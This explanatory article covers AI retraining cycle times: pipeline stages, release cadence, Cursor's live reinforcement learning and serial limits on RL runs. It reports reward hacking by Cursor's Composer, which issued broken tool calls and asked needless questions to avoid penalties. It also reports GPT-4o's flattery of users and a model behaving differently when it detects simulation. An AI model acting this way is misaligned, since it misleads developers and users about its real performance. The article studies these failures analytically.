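# How short an AI model's retraining cycle can get: minimum times for training, testing and rollout

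## What a retraining cycle is and how its length is measured

A retraining cycle is the process of improving an AI model that people already use. The developer collects data on how the model performs, trains it further, tests the result and puts the new version into full use. The length of the cycle determines how long a known fault stays in the product. It is also relevant to the dispute over how much it matters that today's models do not learn while in use.

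A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In most deployed models, the weights stay fixed during use. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant. The assistant's training data ends in January, so it has no information about a software library released in March. It also repeats a mistake on a team's code after the team has corrected it a hundred times.

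Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a chatbot recalls a user's name from a separate database of notes, which the model consults much as it would a web link or an attached file. A team can write down "never use the old function" and have the assistant read it every morning, but everyone without that note will still get the old function until the developer retrains the model.

Developers have reasons to keep the weights fixed. Training on new material can overwrite what a model learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else. Test results also apply only to the version tested, so they go out of date if the weights change with every conversation. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* lists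 issues a team would need to settle before letting a live model change itself routinely, including privacy, deliberate data poisoning, regression testing and rollback (returning users to an earlier version).

How much this limits AI is disputed. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the most valuable information for improving a model emerges only in deployment, and that labs discard it. He estimates that labs spend 30–50% of their computing power serving users, and that almost none of that work improves the model. Patel also presents a serious counterargument, that if the context window (the text a model can take in at once) grows large enough to hold six months of experience at a job, the weights won't need to change. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that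 researchers largely treat continual learning, meaning learning after release, as a matter of managing context. Patel objects that context requires far more storage than weights do. In Llama 3 70B, an older open model, each token (a word or piece of a word) held in context takes up 320 kilobytes, whereas training stores text in the weights at less than a tenth of a bit per token.

Fast retraining would partly solve the problem of fixed weights. If a fix reached every user within a day, fixed weights would hardly matter for mistakes that many users run into, but if it takes three months, users keep running into the same mistakes until then. Retraining helps much less with what only one team knows, because weight updates need many examples of the same lesson. Patel's example is Tab, the autocomplete model in the code editor Cursor, which learns a single objective, which edits users accept,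 from more than 400 million requests a day. Patel expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 (*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, 2026), but still maintains that the learning abilities models lack hold back their productivity (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

### The six stages

Suppose a coding assistant keeps calling a library function that the library's maintainers have renamed, so its code fails to run. Correcting this error takes up to six stages. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account of these stages from a large developer. The company wrote it after withdrawing a faulty update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT.

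The cycle begins with data collection. When users of a coding assistant reject or rewrite a suggestion, or the program crashes, this leaves a record. The developer gathers these cases, removes private information and turns them into practice tasks that can be scored automatically. Coding suits this process because a computer can check whether a program runs.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts each task many times, and the training software scores every complete attempt (an episode), then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers need to choose the scoring criteria carefully, because a reward for code that runs might teach the assistant to avoid the library altogether, which would stop the crashes but not help users who wanted the library. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users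 like the answer, and says that their relative weighting shapes the model's behaviour. This stage produces a checkpoint, a saved version of the weights.

Evaluation means running repeatable tests on the checkpoint. It is quick to check whether the checkpoint uses the new function name, but checking whether it still does everything else as well as before takes longer, so a one-line fix can need a broad set of tests. OpenAI runs test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality, along with safety tests that can block a launch. Its staff also spend what the company calls "significant time" talking to each new model.

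In red-teaming, people or AI systems look for failures that no one has written a test for. A red team might find that the assistant has learned to trust unfamiliar package names and will now install a malicious package if its name is plausible. In OpenAI's 2025 account, this stage was for frontier models (the most capable ones) and risky new kinds of product, so a small fix could have been released without it.

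In a staged rollout, the developer gives the new version to a few users and then to more. OpenAI starts with an A/B test, in which it gives a small number of users the new model and compares their ratings and habits with those of users on the old one. The GPT-4o update passed that test, and its wider rollout then took two days, 24 and 25 April 2025.

The last stage is incident response, which is ideally short. If the retrained assistant breaks older programs that still use the function's former name, the developer has to notice the problem, return users to the previous version, find the cause and add the new cases to the next round of data collection. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to conclude that its update was not working as intended, and the full rollback took about another 24 hours.

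All of this describes a post-training update, which modifies an existing base model. OpenAI made five major updates of that kind to GPT-4o in roughly its first year. A new base model needs pre-training before the six stages, which is a much larger job. Pre-training is the first and longest training run, mostly on predicting text, and Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025) put it at about three months. A company may need both kinds of improvement, and they follow different schedules. In July 2026 Google was planning monthly releases, The Decoder reported, while its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, conceded that the next generation of frontier models would require "much larger base models".

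### Cycle time and release interval

Cycle time is how long one improvement takes to get from an observed failure to a deployed fix. The release interval is the time between consecutive releases. People often quote the release interval as if it were the cycle time, but the interval can be far shorter when cycles overlap.

Take a developer that needs 5 days to collect data, 10 days for RL and 15 days for testing and rollout. If no stage can begin before the previous one ends, the cycle time is 30 days. But the training team need not sit idle while the testers work. Provided that each team handles one update at a time, the schedule can look like this:

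| Update | Data collection | RL | Testing and rollout | In full use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | days 0–5 | days 5–15 | days 15–30 | day 30 |
| B | days 15–20 | days 20–30 | days 30–45 | day 45 |
| C | days 30–35 | days 35–45 | days 45–60 | day 60 |
| D | days 45–50 | days 50–60 | days 60–75 | day 75 |

A new version comes out every 15 days, but each takes 30 days to produce. The interval between versions is set by the slowest stage, while the cycle time is the sum of all the stages. Adding a second testing team would cut the interval to 10 days, because RL would then be the slowest stage, but it would not shorten the cycle time. Users may wait longer than the cycle time for a fix. If someone reports the renamed function on day 36, just too late for update C's data collection, the fix arrives with update D on day 75, 39 days later. Bundling can also delay a fix. OpenAI tests many small changes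 separately and then combines them into one model, so a finished fix may have to wait for the other changes.

In a steady schedule like this one, cycle time equals the release interval multiplied by the number of updates in progress at once (here, 15 × 2). Outsiders can usually see only the release interval.

Google DeepMind's releases in autumn 2026 show how much shorter the interval between releases can be than the time it takes to produce a model. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models. Counting from the announcement of Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the average gap was about 16 days. Yet Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, had told investors on 22 July, ten weeks before that announcement,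 that pre-training for Gemini 4 was already under way. When Argon was announced, only a very limited group of testers had access, with a focus on cybersecurity defence, as Schenck (2026) reported in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*. Google opened the model to developers, businesses and consumers on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The first Gemini 4 model therefore took at least about twelve weeks from pre-training to general access, and probably more, since Pichai did not say when the run began. The later models were presumably quicker to make, and some improved only slightly on the one before. Neon, for example, scored one point above its predecessor, Carbon, on Artificial Analysis's main index. The release dates don't show how long any single improvement in Neon took to reach users.

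Frequent releases in one of a company's model lines can also hide a slow cycle in another. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that Google had shipped four models in its cheaper Flash line in 106 days but had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Pichai had promised for June. Six weeks before that report, Pichai had described the model as "currently in testing".

### How much a speed-up can save

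AI assistance will not speed up every stage equally, and the slow remainder soon dominates. The standard way to work this out is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. If a fraction p of the work can go s times faster and the rest cannot change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose 20 days of a 30-day cycle can go ten times faster. The accelerated fraction p is then 2/3, its speedup s is 10, and the overall speedup S is 2.5. The cycle shrinks to 12 days, two for the accelerated part and ten for the rest. Even if the accelerated part took no time, the cycle would still take 10 days. Past a certain point, better tools for the accelerated part save little. Here they can save at most two more days, while halving the rest would save five.

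Saving time shortens the cycle only if the time is saved on the critical path, the chain of stages that must follow one another. Writing the tests in an hour instead of a week doesn't help if the testers would have spent that week waiting for a checkpoint anyway. The law assumes a fixed list of tasks, but AI assistance may change the list by making a step unnecessary or by producing so many candidate versions that checking them becomes the new bottleneck.

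How short a retraining cycle can get depends a good deal on why its remaining delays are hard to cut. Some delays are serial, meaning that one step needs the result of another. For example, the model must finish a long coding task before anyone can score it. Extra chips let the developer run more such tasks at once, but they do not make the longest one end sooner. Other delays are statistical, because the developer has to see enough cases. If the retrained assistant corrupts a file in one session out of 10,000, and the test group produces 1,000 sessions a day, the fault will appear about once every ten days. A larger test group shortens that wait but exposes more people to the fault.

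Some waits are chosen. A company policy or a law may require a week of observation before a wider release, and whoever made the rule can shorten or lengthen that period. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when the A/B results look good, and proposed an additional opt-in trial phase for some updates. Chosen waits are not always distinct from statistical ones, since a fixed week of observation is often a rough substitute for a statistical requirement that nobody has calculated.

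### Four views of what sets the minimum

People who disagree about the shortest possible cycle often have different updates in mind, and they also disagree about which of these waits are unavoidable. Some think almost nothing slows a narrow update with plentiful live feedback, and the usual example is Cursor's five-hour cycle. Others think training sets the limit, because episodes and weight updates take serial time that more chips cannot remove. A third group thinks testing sets the limit, because a developer can produce a new checkpoint faster than anyone can establish that it is safe and no worse than the old one. A fourth thinks some failures appear only among real users, so no amount of work before release can replace days or weeks of exposure.

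## The view that hours are enough: models updated from live use

The best evidence that a retraining cycle can take hours comes from Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model, Tab, from live use. It applies the same method to Composer, a larger model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Both systems predate SpaceX's acquisition of the company in August 2026. SpaceX has since renamed the Cursor editor Grok Build, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026).

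### Tab

Tab runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, so it handles 400 million requests a day. According to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier versions offered too many suggestions that people didn't want. Cursor dealt with this through online RL, which trains a model while people use it. The company deploys a checkpoint, records which suggestions users accept or reject, trains on those records and repeats the process with the next checkpoint.

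Turning a keystroke into a reward takes very little software. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how a team that develops RL software tried to reproduce Cursor's method. The team modified an open-source editor plugin to report an acceptance when the user presses Tab, and a rejection if the user makes some other edit or ten seconds pass without that keypress. That report is the reward, so the developer doesn't need to train a second model to predict what people would like. The team had too few users for a live test, so it had another AI model score the suggestions from 0 to 10 instead. A small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9, slightly above that of a model from the same family with about 20 times as many weights. The experiment supports the training method but can't show how well it works with real users, who are slower and less consistent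 than an AI judge.

Rewards of this kind can also teach a model when not to make a suggestion. Suppose an accepted suggestion scores one point, a rejected one loses a point, and no suggestion scores zero. A suggestion then has a positive average score only if the user is more likely than not to accept it. If the developer increases the penalty for rejections, the model will make fewer suggestions.

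The version of Tab that Cursor released in September 2025 made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to ignore. For example, if they had been accepting 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79, and the number they ignored would fall from 70 to about 49.

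### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer is a harder case because a single request can lead to dozens of steps before the user sees a result. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that Cursor could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Users get it through Auto, the setting in which Cursor chooses the model.

A cycle starts with a checkpoint already in use. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it, and software in the editor and on Cursor's servers converts their responses into rewards. The training system then uses those rewards to update all the model's weights. Cursor checks the new checkpoint for unexpected regressions with a set of evaluations, including CursorBench, its own software engineering test. If they show no significant regressions, Cursor deploys the checkpoint and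 starts collecting data from its use.

Getting the new weights to the servers takes very little of the five hours. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of the infrastructure company Fireworks described this process for Composer 2, which Cursor launched in March 2026. The full model is about a terabyte, but one step of RL changes only some of the weights, so the engineers send only the changes, in a file that can be 20 times smaller. The transfer usually takes less than a minute, and the servers pause for perhaps 30 seconds to load the new weights. Cursor uses the same technology for its live updates. Jackson and colleagues don't break down the five hours, but data collection, training and evaluation must account for nearly all of that time.

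Cursor A/B tested the method on an earlier model, Composer 1.5. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and latency (the time users waited for the model) fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, and Jackson and colleagues don't report how many users or updates it took to achieve them. But the results show that live training improved a product already in wide use, on measures closer to what programmers care about than a benchmark score.

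Live training has another advantage besides speed. It uses real users and projects, so it avoids two problems with the simulated environments in which developers normally train coding models. First, Jackson and colleagues argue that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Second, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, told Sequoia Capital that the model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and it then behaves differently from how it behaves with customers.

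### Why training on current data favours short cycles

Cursor keeps the cycle short partly because it wants its data to be on-policy, meaning that the version it is training is also the version that produced the data. RL estimates how a small change in the weights would affect the average reward. If π is the model, θ its weights, y an answer and R(y) the reward for that answer, the standard estimate is

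∇J(θ) = average of R(y) × ∇ log π(y), over answers y that the current model gives

The term ∇ log π(y) is the direction in which to move the weights to make answer y more likely. Training moves the weights in that direction for good answers and in the opposite direction for bad ones. The formula holds only if the answers come from the current model. Once the weights have changed, the old answers are samples from a different model and may include many mistakes that the new version no longer makes.

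Trainers can correct for this by weighting each old answer by how much likelier the new model is to give it than the old model was, but the correction soon becomes unreliable. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the new model makes each token of a 500-token answer just 1% likelier, the answer becomes about 145 times likelier (1.01^500), and a handful of such answers can dominate the estimate. Trainers usually cap the weights, which keeps training stable but makes the estimate less accurate.

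A batch of live data can therefore be used for one update, or perhaps a few, before it goes stale. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours can make up to 144 updates in a 30-day month, each with fresh data, while one that releases weekly gets about four fresh batches. The weekly developer can either make only a few updates or reuse each batch for many, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data makes the model more likely to overdo a behaviour that has stopped helping.

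The same requirement prevents Cursor from overlapping its cycles the way the developer in the earlier schedule did. The training system has to wait while users try the new checkpoint, and users then wait for it to produce the next one. Cassano told Sequoia Capital that this leaves the chips idle for long periods. The interval between Composer's live updates is therefore about as long as the time needed to complete one.

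One update may not fix a fault. Live feedback is noisy because each request produces only one attempt, which makes it hard to tell whether the model did badly or the task was unusually difficult. In a simulation, Dzhulgakov explained, the developer can have the model try the same task 16 or even 128 times and compare the results. With live feedback, Cursor needs very large batches to average out the noise. If only a few users in each batch see the assistant use a library function's old name, one update may make the new name slightly likelier without making it the model's first choice. The fix might take ten updates, or about two days, which is still very fast by industry standards.

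Large batches are also why few companies can copy the schedule. Suppose a model like Tab needed one hour of Tab's traffic, about 17 million requests, for each update. A product with a thousandth of the traffic would need about six weeks to collect as much data.

### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when a model learns to raise its score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. Jackson and colleagues consider it a bigger risk in live training than in simulation, because the model can also exploit any part of the product that feeds into the reward. They describe two cases.

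The first involved tool calls, the instructions that Composer issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so a broken call could never receive a negative reward. Suppose the model has a 30% chance of completing a difficult task, with one point for success and minus one for failure. A real attempt scores −0.4 on average, while a broken call gets no score. Training therefore made real attempts at such tasks less likely, and broken calls became a growing share of the model's output. Composer eventually learned to issue broken calls when it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and counting them as failures.

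In the other case, part of the reward depended on the quality of the edits Composer made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. This is harder to correct, because a good assistant does ask questions when a request is ambiguous. Nothing in the reward eventually made asking another question worse than editing, so the share of responses with edits kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward function, and the editing rate then stabilised.

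Cursor argues that live training makes it harder for a model to get away with cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark shows that the score is wrong. Real users are trying to get work done, so they will complain about a bad edit or undo it. Jackson and colleagues write that each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training system.

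The two cases only partly support this view. Users' annoyance can correct the model only if it affects the reward. In the tool-call case, Cursor was discarding the examples in which the model had let users down, and in the other, the reward gave too little weight to edits that users never received. Someone at Cursor caught the second problem by watching a separate measure, the editing rate. People then had to diagnose the fault and rewrite the reward. Jackson and colleagues don't report how long either problem took to fix. Until it was fixed, each five-hour update could make it worse.

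Users are also poor judges of some faults. A programmer may keep code with a security hole, and training would then reward the model for writing more code like that. Users may even prefer the faulty behaviour. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update made the model flatter its users, and those in the A/B test seemed to like it. Cursor's reply therefore works best for failures that users notice and dislike within an hour.

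### Other companies that update from use

*RL in Real Life*, an essay by the venture capital firm Greylock, names Cognition, another maker of AI coding tools, alongside Cursor as an early user of online RL based on accepted suggestions. The evidence for general-purpose chatbots is much weaker. According to Basenor's *Grok 4.20 Is Live*, a blog post by a company that sells car accessories, Elon Musk's xAI launched Grok 4.20 in February 2026 with a "Rapid Learning Architecture" that updates the model every week from real-world use. The first two beta versions came out two weeks apart, on 17 February and 3 March. It is unclear from that marketing name whether xAI was retraining the weights on users' conversations or shipping ordinary fixes every week.

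Airbnb has reached a similar speed with a different method. *Airbnb's Same-Day Bug Fix Pipeline for Prod LLMs* (ByteByteGo, 2026) describes how the company's engineers came to fix narrow faults in a deployed language model within a day. They had been slow because they couldn't quickly tell whether a change had helped or hurt. They made their evaluation more reliable, made small model updates that each targeted one problem, and tested each change in the complete production system. This is good evidence that a same-day cycle is possible outside code editors. It also suggests that evaluation was the main obstacle, even for a company with one product and a narrow fault to fix.

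*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a model can learn from use, regardless of speed. The team trained a code-completion model on the work of developers at Tencent Cloud. Tab's reward records only whether the user accepted a suggestion, but Echo also captures what the user wrote instead. The system records the code before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer has moved on, and then extracts whatever code is now between them. A second AI model trims this to the length of a sensible suggestion, and the first model is trained to produce the result. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and the improvement carried over to users outside the company. A correction contains far more information than a yes or no, so this approach might need fewer interactions for each improvement than Tab's.

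GitHub, whose Copilot competes with Cursor, has also revised its completion models in response to developer feedback. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports a 12% higher acceptance rate for a new custom model. Gains like these don't require a five-hour cycle, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same model updated every few hours and every few weeks. The argument about on-policy data is therefore the main support for the claim that more frequent updates in themselves improve the result.

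### How far the case extends

Cursor's models are built for one job, which Cassano described to Sequoia Capital as software engineering "inside Cursor and inside Cursor only". Cursor therefore has little reason to care if an update makes Composer worse at explaining a medical test result. The developer of a general chatbot has to check medicine, law, languages and everything else its users ask about. In most of those subjects, the developer gets no signal equivalent to a user keeping an edit in their code.

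Even Cursor may not keep getting feedback this quickly. In March 2026 most users responded to an edit within an hour, but the company expects agents to work for several hours between responses as their tasks get longer. Cassano said that Cursor was trying to update more often than "every few hours" while it worked out the right training settings, but would have to lengthen the interval again later. This appears to be the latest public statement about the interval. If Cassano is right, the five-hour cycle suits a particular stage in the development of coding agents, and better agents will be updated less often.

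The published procedure also goes straight from automated evaluations to deployment. Jackson and colleagues mention no red-teaming or outside review. That may be reasonable for a small change to a coding assistant, but the five hours cover fewer stages than OpenAI's process for a major model, so comparing the two directly would be misleading. A red team might, for instance, check whether a group of users could train the model to recommend a malicious package by repeatedly accepting that suggestion. Billions of tokens from other users would offer little protection if hardly any of them concerned that kind of package.

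Frequent small updates can let a gradual decline go unnoticed. Suppose each update makes the model 0.1% worse at some task that the reward doesn't measure. If the developer compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, an evaluation that can't detect declines smaller than 1% would miss every drop, yet after 144 updates the model would be about 13% worse. The developer can catch this by also comparing each checkpoint with one from a month earlier. This needn't add much time, but it works only if the evaluations cover the task.

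The most important limit is that live training needs a good model to start from. People won't use a bad one, so they won't generate the feedback that would improve it. Cassano called this the paradox of the method, and said Cursor teaches its models to reason and use tools in simulation before customers see them. Dzhulgakov called the live stage "the cherry on top". Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, a model with a trillion weights that the Chinese company Moonshot had trained and made public. Cursor then trained it further, first on a large amount of code and then with large-scale RL on simulated tasks.

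Its successor, Composer 2.5, started from the same base model. Cursor improved it by using 25 times as many synthetic training tasks, many of them harder, and by giving the model written feedback during RL, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. So even Cursor, which has the best-known five-hour cycle, relied heavily on slower training away from users to get from one numbered version to the next. It has also begun training new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware, which can't be done with live feedback.

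## The view that training sets the minimum: time that more chips cannot remove

People who think training sets the minimum argue that more chips can shorten an RL run only so far, because its updates must happen one after another and each has to wait for a piece of work that can't be split up. They say this limit holds even in simulation, where developers don't have to wait for users and can collect as many attempts as they can pay for.

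### One step of reinforcement learning

In *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026) describe how two sets of chips share the work of an RL step. One set, the generator, runs the current model to produce a batch of episodes. Coding episodes take place in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where mistakes do no harm. After software scores the episodes, the other set, the trainer, updates the model's weights and sends them to the generator for the next batch.

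The scores matter only in comparison with each other. In GRPO, the most common method for open models, the model attempts each task 8 or 16 times, and the trainer makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. If all the attempts succeed or all fail, their scores are the same and the model learns nothing from them.

In synchronous training, the trainer waits until the whole batch has finished. Garg and Li (2025) gave a small example of this wait in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, a talk about their company, Applied Compute. They had an open model, Qwen-30B, attempt 40 arithmetic problems 32 times each. About 99% of the 1,280 attempts finished within 40 seconds. The last 1%, about 13 attempts, took another 80 seconds, while most of the computing capacity sat idle.

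Extra chips do little to speed up those 13 attempts because a model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every token, the hardware has to read the model's weights from memory, so memory speed determines how fast the model writes.

The updates are serial too. In strictly synchronous training, each batch of episodes must come from the weights that the previous update produced. Let N be the number of updates in a run, t_episode the time taken by the longest episode in each step, and t_update the time needed to compute the new weights and distribute them. The length of the run, T, then has a minimum:

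T ≥ N × (t_episode + t_update)

More chips can shorten t_update, but they hardly affect t_episode. Suppose the model writes 100 tokens a second and the longest episode in each step has 100,000 tokens. That episode takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Even if the updates took no time, 500 steps would take about 6 days. If the longest episode in each step had a million tokens, the same run would take about 58 days.

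Developers already train on episodes of this kind. The Chinese lab DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that extending the maximum length to a million tokens during RL kept improving the model's results on very long tasks. Time spent outside the model also counts. In a run with a limit of 128,000 tokens, Chen and colleagues recorded one episode that took 7,500 seconds, just over two hours. Even if the episode used all 128,000 tokens, it averaged only 17 a second, so some of that time may have gone on running code or waiting for a sandbox. If every step contained an episode that slow, 500 synchronous updates would take 43 days.

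### How much time the slowest episodes take

Generating episodes is usually the longest part of a step. *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, puts it at 50–80% of step time, citing earlier training systems. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements of 63–87% on three tasks typical of production training at Moonshot. In one of these tasks, which used the 72-billion-weight model Qwen2-VL-72B, generation took 63% of each step, and for nearly half of that time only a few very long episodes were still running. Waiting for those episodes therefore took nearly a third of the whole run.

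Some of that delay came from poor scheduling. Early in each step, the chips ran short of memory, so the system kept interrupting episodes and later had to redo part of the work. Qin and colleagues noticed that attempts at the same task tend to be about equally long. Their system runs one attempt early to estimate the length of the others, starts the long ones first, and moves work between chips as memory fills up. These changes and a faster way of generating text cut the time spent waiting for the slowest episodes by 72–94% on 256 GPUs (the chips that most labs use for training), while keeping training fully synchronous.

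Better scheduling can shorten a step to the length of its longest episode, but no further. In *TAILROLL* (2026), Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 32 billion weights, on Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. In every workload they tested, the longest episode set the minimum time for generating a batch, and the actual time was usually within 1% of that minimum. A scheduler given the length of every episode in advance finished within 0.2% of the ordinary one's time.

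The system uses both remaining ways to save time. First, it moves other episodes off the chips running the longest one, because an episode that shares its chips with 255 others runs at about half the speed it would reach alone. This is an exception to the rule that more chips can't speed up an episode, but it can at most double the speed. Second, the system stops a slow episode once enough other attempts at the same task have finished for the trainer to compare them. Together these changes cut the full step time by 21–22% on long reasoning tasks, and the models earned similar rewards over 300 steps.

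Stopping long episodes early may harm the model in ways that would not show up in a 300-step test. Hu and colleagues argue that the longest episodes are often the most valuable because they contain the most intricate reasoning. A developer that regularly discards them may produce a model that is good mainly at short tasks.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part II: ROLL Flash*, tested the effect of extra hardware by training 8-billion-weight Qwen3 models on 16 to 128 GPUs. When answers were short on average but varied a lot in length, synchronous training eventually stopped getting much faster as they added GPUs. Each GPU had less work to do, so a larger share of the time was spent waiting for the slowest answers.

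### Asynchronous training and policy lag

The usual way to avoid this wait is asynchronous training, in which the trainer updates the weights using whichever episodes have finished while the generator continues with the rest. With longer answers, averaging 11,000 tokens, Lu and colleagues got 7.6 times the throughput from eight times as many GPUs using this method. At 128 GPUs, it was about twice as fast as synchronous training.

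The drawback is that a long episode may be out of date by the time the trainer uses it. The number of updates made between the start of an episode and its use is its policy lag, and developers usually cap it. Call the cap k. If an episode starts just after update 0, the trainer can make k more updates while it runs, but the next one, update k + 1, is the last that may use it. So the trainer either waits for the episode to finish or throws it away. If it throws nothing away, it can make at most k + 1 updates in the time the longest episode takes, and the minimum becomes roughly

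T ≥ N × t_episode / (k + 1)

With k = 0, this is the synchronous formula without the update time. With k = 8, the 58-day run falls to about 6.4 days, and the 6-day run to about 15 hours.

Lu and colleagues derive a formula with the same factor of k + 1 that also includes the number of chips. If W is the total chip time that a batch needs and C is the number of chips, then with the chips divided well between generation and training,

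time per step ≤ W/C + t_episode/(k + 1)

This is an upper limit, so a real system may do better. It is useful because it separates computation from serial time. Doubling the number of chips halves the computation time, W/C. Serial time, the other term, falls only if the longest episode gets faster or the developer accepts more lag. A company with few chips spends most of its time on computation and gains little from extra lag. This may be why a lag of 2 was enough in most of the team's tests. On 40 GPUs, a lag of 1 raised throughput by 28% and a lag of 2 by 64%, and more lag added nothing further. Developers with thousands of chips and longer episodes would probably want a higher cap. Chen and colleagues allowed a lag of up to 16 updates in two runs that used 256 GPUs each.

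Researchers have to find out by experiment how much lag a model can tolerate before the corrections for old data become too unreliable. The results so far are encouraging. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-weight model on mathematics and found that capping the lag at 4 worked as well as capping it at 8. Lu and colleagues found that caps of 2 and 8 gave about the same final accuracy as synchronous training. Hu and colleagues found that, with a cap of 3, rewards over 100 steps closely followed those of a synchronous run.

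These tests mostly used mathematics problems and answers of at most a few tens of thousands of tokens. They are weak evidence that a lag of 8 is safe with million-token episodes, which give two versions of a model far more chances to diverge. Qin and colleagues report that many developers still prefer synchronous training because its results are more stable and easier to reproduce, and its faults are easier to trace. For a developer that avoids lag for these reasons, the 58-day figure applies rather than the 6.4-day one.

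Asynchronous training also changes which episodes the model learns from. Short episodes finish first, so they dominate the early batches. DeepSeek, which now uses asynchronous training for nearly all its RL tasks, counters this by discarding some of the short episodes that finish early and by limiting how many episodes from each set of tasks can run at once.

### Changing the weights in mid-episode

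Some systems load new weights into the generator while an episode is still running. The first part of the episode then comes from an older version of the model and the rest from newer ones, so the average token is less out of date. Whether this shortens the minimum training time depends on how the developer counts lag.

Garg and Li describe an episode that starts under version t of the model and continues under versions t + 1 and t + 2. The trainer then uses the episode to turn version t + 3 into version t + 4. By then, its first tokens are three versions old and its last tokens are one version old. If no token may be more than two versions old, the trainer has to delay an update until the episode finishes, as it would if the model had not changed mid-episode.

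The wait disappears if the trainer can use the episode but ignore its oldest tokens. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes how DeepSeek does this. When enough episodes have finished, the system pauses the others at whatever token they have reached, updates the weights, and resumes those episodes under the new version. The trainer later leaves out tokens that are too stale. The formula with k + 1 is then no longer a strict minimum, because the trainer can make any number of updates while a long episode runs.

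Ignoring older tokens saves time, but the model learns less from long episodes. Suppose a million-token episode takes 10,000 seconds and the trainer makes an update every 200 seconds. If it ignores tokens more than about 8 updates old, the model learns from only the last 1,600 seconds, or 16% of the episode. In a long programming task, the decision that determined success or failure may have come in the first hour. DeepSeek doesn't give its threshold, so it may discard less than this, but any such cut-off removes the beginnings of the longest episodes first.

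Tasks that alter files cause another problem, because when a paused coding episode resumes, the sandbox still contains half-finished edits by an earlier version of the model. The new version has to continue from edits it might never have made, and the trainer then rewards or penalises it for the outcome. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

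Meituan's DORA system avoids both problems by keeping several versions of the model running at once, so that each episode finishes under the version that started it. Meituan used it on 4,096 chips to train a model with about 500 billion weights. Generation was 3.6 times faster than with the company's well-tuned synchronous system on mathematics and tool-use tasks, and up to 6.2 times faster on tasks for AI agents. But DORA retires its oldest version only when all of that version's episodes have finished, and it limits how many versions can run at once. It therefore makes much better use of the chips but is still subject to the minimum time that a lag cap imposes.

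### How long published runs took

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives unusually full figures. The RL run that produced R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, or just over eight days. During the run's 10,400 updates, the model's score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. R1 itself, which combined RL with other training, took about 80 hours on the same number of GPUs.

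The R1-Zero run is a good test of the formula. Episodes could be up to 32,768 tokens long for the first 8,200 updates and up to 65,536 after that. If at least one episode in every step had reached the limit at 100 tokens a second, a fully synchronous run would have taken at least 48 days. DeepSeek was able to finish in eight days because it generated 8,192 episodes at a time and split them into 16 batches, with one update for each. The episodes in the last batch were therefore 15 updates old, and with k = 15 the minimum falls from 48 days to 3. On these assumptions, computation and overheads took most of the eight days, and more chips could have shortened that part.

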